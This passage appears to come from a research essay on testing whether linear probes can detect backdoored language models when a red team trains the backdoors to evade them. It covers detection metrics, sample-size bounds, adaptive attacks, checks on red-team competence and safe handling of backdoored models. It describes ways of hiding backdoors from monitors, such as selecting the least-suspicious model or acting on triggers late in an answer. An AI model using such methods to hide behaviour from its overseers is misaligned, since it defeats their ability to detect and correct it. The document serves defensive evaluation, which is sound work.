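A drop from 1.00 to 0.74 would look like successful concealment even though the probe had caught every defection. The evaluator should therefore label each prompt by what the model does, sampling several answers because the model may not always behave the same way on the same prompt.

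Any minimum success rate would be somewhat arbitrary, so plotting detection against success rate for every concealed model is more informative than discarding those with less reliable backdoors. The plot would show whether a red team can make a backdoor much harder to detect by making it slightly less reliable.

An evaluator can check whether a planted backdoor still works by supplying the trigger and observing the model's behaviour. Such checks are harder for other kinds of hidden behaviour. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who have trained a model to hide a belief may struggle to verify that it still holds the belief.

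### Measuring the signal

The evaluator measures salience at every layer with the variance ratio that Anthropic used. All five versions are tested on the same prompts, because a more varied set would raise the within-group variance and lower the ratio even if the model had not changed.

The evaluator then reports both the frozen probe's AUROC and its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, since the detection rate can fall while AUROC barely changes. Even a good detection rate may not be enough when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 sets off the backdoor, a million prompts contain 100 triggered ones. A probe that catches 87 of them at a 1% false-alarm rate also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The evaluator should also measure the detection rate at the much lower false-alarm rates that a busy service would need.

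Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which probes AI agents for signs that they are about to give in to a recruiter, accounts for this by resampling whole families of related cases 1,000 times while leaving the probe unchanged. For one of its models, the AUROC on test episodes was 0.82, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which is wide enough to include both a mediocre monitor and a very good one.

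The same paper found that leaks were more common in early rounds, so a monitor that simply rated early rounds as risky would score well. It therefore compared cases only within the same scenario and round. In a backdoor test, comparing the two versions of each prompt serves the same purpose.

### Looking again with the right labels

If the frozen probe misses a concealed backdoor, the evaluator fits a second linear probe using the true labels, only to diagnose the miss. If the second probe fails at the original layer and token, the evaluator tries other positions, including tokens in the model's answer, and then more flexible classifiers. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, which also reads the last token of the prompt, might miss behaviour that the model computes only while writing its answer. In their experiments, models that acted on a trigger several tokens into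 the answer still gave a signal at the end of the prompt, but behaviour that emerges much later may not.

When the labelled probe succeeds at the original layer, its direction helps explain why the frozen probe failed. If concealment has reduced the distance between the two groups, the signal is weaker. If the distance is unchanged but the frozen probe is less aligned with the direction separating the groups, the signal is as strong as before but lies in a different direction, and it might be detectable with a different set of questions.

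A labelled probe may also succeed by recognising the trigger's text, which leaves traces in any model that processes it, rather than by detecting the coming defection. In the experiment on recruited agents, a probe on one model scored 0.98 and a classifier trained on the text alone scored 0.96, so access to activations added little. The evaluator should fit the same labelled probe to the harmlessly fine-tuned model. If the probe identifies the triggered coding prompts just as easily there, its success on the concealed model is not evidence that the activations reveal the coming defection.

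The evaluator should keep training the probe on more labelled examples until its score levels off. If the probe still fails, the information may still be there, but nobody has found it. The frozen probe would have failed whether the information had moved or no method could find it, but the first case calls for a better probe and the second is a reason to rely on other defences.

### Adapting, then testing on fresh models

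After the first round, the blue team learns which models had concealed backdoors and may change its probe, for example by choosing other questions, combining several layers or setting a different threshold. The new probe will almost certainly do better on the first-round models because the changes were based on them, so those models are no longer a fair test.

Testing the revised probe on new models from the same red-team method would show whether the improvement is more than overfitting, but it would not let the red team respond to the revision. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, and requires a new attack whenever the defence changes. It compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. The blue team should therefore freeze its revised probe and give it to the fully informed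 red team, which should train new models against it. The evaluator should then score those models once. Results on both sets of models are worth reporting, because comparing them shows how much of the improvement survives an attacker's response.

The blue team should not know which version each fresh model is, and ideally should never have access to the models. In the TrojAI programme, which studied hidden triggers in AI models, the US standards institute NIST used a secure test system to run competing teams' detectors on models the teams could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes reference sets that included both clean models and models with many kinds of planted trigger. A defection probe would suit this arrangement well because, once its recipe is fixed, it can run without anyone having to make judgements.

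The evaluator can also test whether the probe helps human auditors. Smith and colleagues suggest adversarial games in which only some players have a lie detector, so that the difference in win rates measures the detector's value without labels for individual lies. The evaluator could give the probe to a random half of the blue teams and compare how many models each half judges correctly. The games need to vary, because a detector could otherwise succeed by learning something peculiar to one game. In the party game Werewolf, for example, a detector that only identified the werewolves would seem good at detecting lies.

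### Reading the results

The table shows what each pattern of results implies for the argument that a probe's success on ordinary, salient backdoors is weak evidence about whether it can catch concealed ones. The concealed backdoors still work unless otherwise noted.

| Result | Verdict on the argument |
|---|---|
| The probe also separates the prompts in the untouched or harmlessly fine-tuned model | No verdict. The probe responds to the prompts or the fine-tuning |
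| The probe fails on the ordinary backdoor | No verdict. There was no success to carry over |
| The probe catches the ordinary backdoor but misses the mixed-data version | Supported even without an attacker. The probe relied on narrow training data |
| Salience and detection fall under concealment, and a labelled probe succeeds | Strongly supported. The signal is still there but too faint for the generic probe |
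| Detection falls but salience does not | Conclusion supported for a different reason. The signal has turned away from the probe's direction |
| Detection falls and no labelled probe succeeds | Conclusion supported. Better linear probes may not help either |
| Salience falls but detection holds | Conclusion weakened. The probe was aimed well enough to manage without high salience |
| Neither falls, against a competent and fully informed red team | Conclusion weakened further. The pressure to conceal did not work |
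| Detection falls only in models whose backdoors have stopped working | Conclusion weakened. Hiding costs the attacker the backdoor |
| Detection falls only against the fully informed red team | Supported for insiders but not for outside suppliers |

Real results may fall under different rows for different triggers. A probe might still catch a concealed backdoor that makes the model give dangerous advice but no longer catch one that makes it insert subtle bugs. The evaluator should report a verdict for each combination, since an average would describe neither result accurately.

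### How many models the test needs

To estimate how often a probe misses concealed backdoors, the evaluator has to count each model, rather than each prompt, as one sample. A thousand prompts to one model reveal a lot about that model but almost nothing about other models. *Backdoor in the Loop* accordingly describes its results as separation between inputs, rather than as a finding about independently trained models.

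Suppose the evaluator tests k models with p prompts each, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's results on two prompts to the same model. For estimating an average detection rate, the prompts are worth about

k · p / (1 + (p − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ten models, 1,000 prompts each and a ρ of 0.3, this comes to 33. Adding more prompts would hardly change the figure, because it can never exceed k / ρ.

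A simpler calculation applies when the evaluator gives each model a single result, caught or missed. The rule for this also has to come before the test. It might count a model as caught if the probe flags at least half of its defections at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the probe misses a share m of the models that a certain kind of attack produces, it will catch n of them in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect run:

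m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Concealed models tested, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A probe that catches all ten models with concealed backdoors in a test might still miss a quarter of such models. A single miss among 30 models raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 9.5% to about 15%, and an evaluator who has seen one miss needs to test 93 models in total to bring the bound down to 5%. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator needs to test 59 clean models without a false accusation to show that the rate of false accusations is probably below 5%.

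These bounds assume that the models are independent samples of one kind of attack. Thirty models that differ only in their random seed may all be caught, or all missed, for the same reason. If the 30 models come from three attack methods, and the probe catches either all or none of the models from each method, the evaluator has only three independent observations. Catching all 30 then gives an upper bound of 63% on the miss rate.

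Showing that concealment hurts the probe takes far fewer models. Each concealed model has an ordinary twin, so the evaluator can compare them in pairs. If concealment made no difference, the concealed model would have the lower detection rate in all five pairs only one time in 32. A small laboratory could test for this effect with a handful of matched sets, but a company that wanted to rely on the probe would need dozens of concealed models for each kind of attack it feared.

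Even a probe that misses only 5% of backdoored models may offer little protection against an attacker who has the probe. The attacker can train several models, score them and release the one the probe rates least suspicious. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of evading the probe, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. An attacker without the probe can't select models this way, which is another reason to report results separately for each level of attacker knowledge.

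### When the red team fails

A perfect detection record may mean only that the red team was not very good. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. They also say that random testing is no substitute for a skilled attacker, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, while an adversary will search for that case.

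Research on other defences supports the objection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attacked 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read). Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but its stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also treats attacks that aren't adapted to the defence as useful only for a baseline. These defences protect a model from hostile inputs, whereas a backdoor detector has to catch a hostile model, so the figures don't apply directly to backdoor detection. If anything, backdoor detectors may do worse, because a red team that controls the training has more freedom than one that can only write prompts.

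The evaluator can at least check that the red team is competent by adapting tests that Carlini and colleagues recommend for attacks on image classifiers. The team should first defeat a deliberately weak probe. If it can't, it has probably made a mistake. Stronger pressure to conceal should lower detection. If the team no longer has to keep the backdoor working, it should be able to push detection down to chance, and if it can't, the attack is probably faulty. Doubling the effort should eventually stop lowering detection, which suggests that the method has reached its limit. Results from several teams with different methods are also more convincing than results from one team that tries small variations of the same idea.

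Selective reporting can make a probe look better or worse than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reported its evaluation of all 13 defences it chose, to avoid suspicion of cherry-picking. An evaluator of probes should likewise report the results for every concealed model the red team submitted, including those the probe caught easily.

After these checks, a red team's failure supports only the claim that teams with the stated knowledge, time and computing power did not evade this probe. The claim is useful if real attackers face similar limits, and it weakens as training becomes cheaper or better methods appear. Haselhorst and colleagues say of their own detector that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and the same is true of a probe, however many attacks fail. A red team's success is much easier to interpret, because one working backdoor that the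 probe misses proves that evasion is possible.

### Handling the models safely

Running the test produces models with working, hard-to-detect backdoors and the software that made them. Carlini and colleagues argue strongly for releasing code and trained models, because outsiders often find mistakes that the original researchers missed. In one earlier analysis, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as evaluating them. But the advice to release code and models was about defences, and the most reusable product of this test would be an attack.

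Backdoor researchers have usually published their detectors but withheld the dangerous parts of their work. Mahmoud and colleagues released code for finding and evaluating their features but not the backdoored models or poisoned data, and they acknowledge that their findings could help attackers avoid the features that defenders monitor. Haselhorst and colleagues also withheld their harmful models and the examples used to train the triggered behaviour. For a concealment test, the evaluator could publish the probe, the ordinary prompts, the scores for every model and the rules for counting a detection, and let vetted researchers inspect the concealment code under supervision. Outside teams could still test new detectors by submitting them to a closed system like TrojAI's.

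The models should stay on isolated machines, without internet access or tools, and the evaluator should run any sabotaged code only in a disposable environment. Small models are safer than large ones because they can do less if they escape. Replacing the harmful behaviour with something innocuous, such as a switch to another language, would also be safer, but a probe built from questions about danger would probably miss it. A reasonable compromise is to use insecure code in toy programs that nobody would deploy. A company that tests the probe it relies on should replace it afterwards, because the fully informed red team will know how to evade it.
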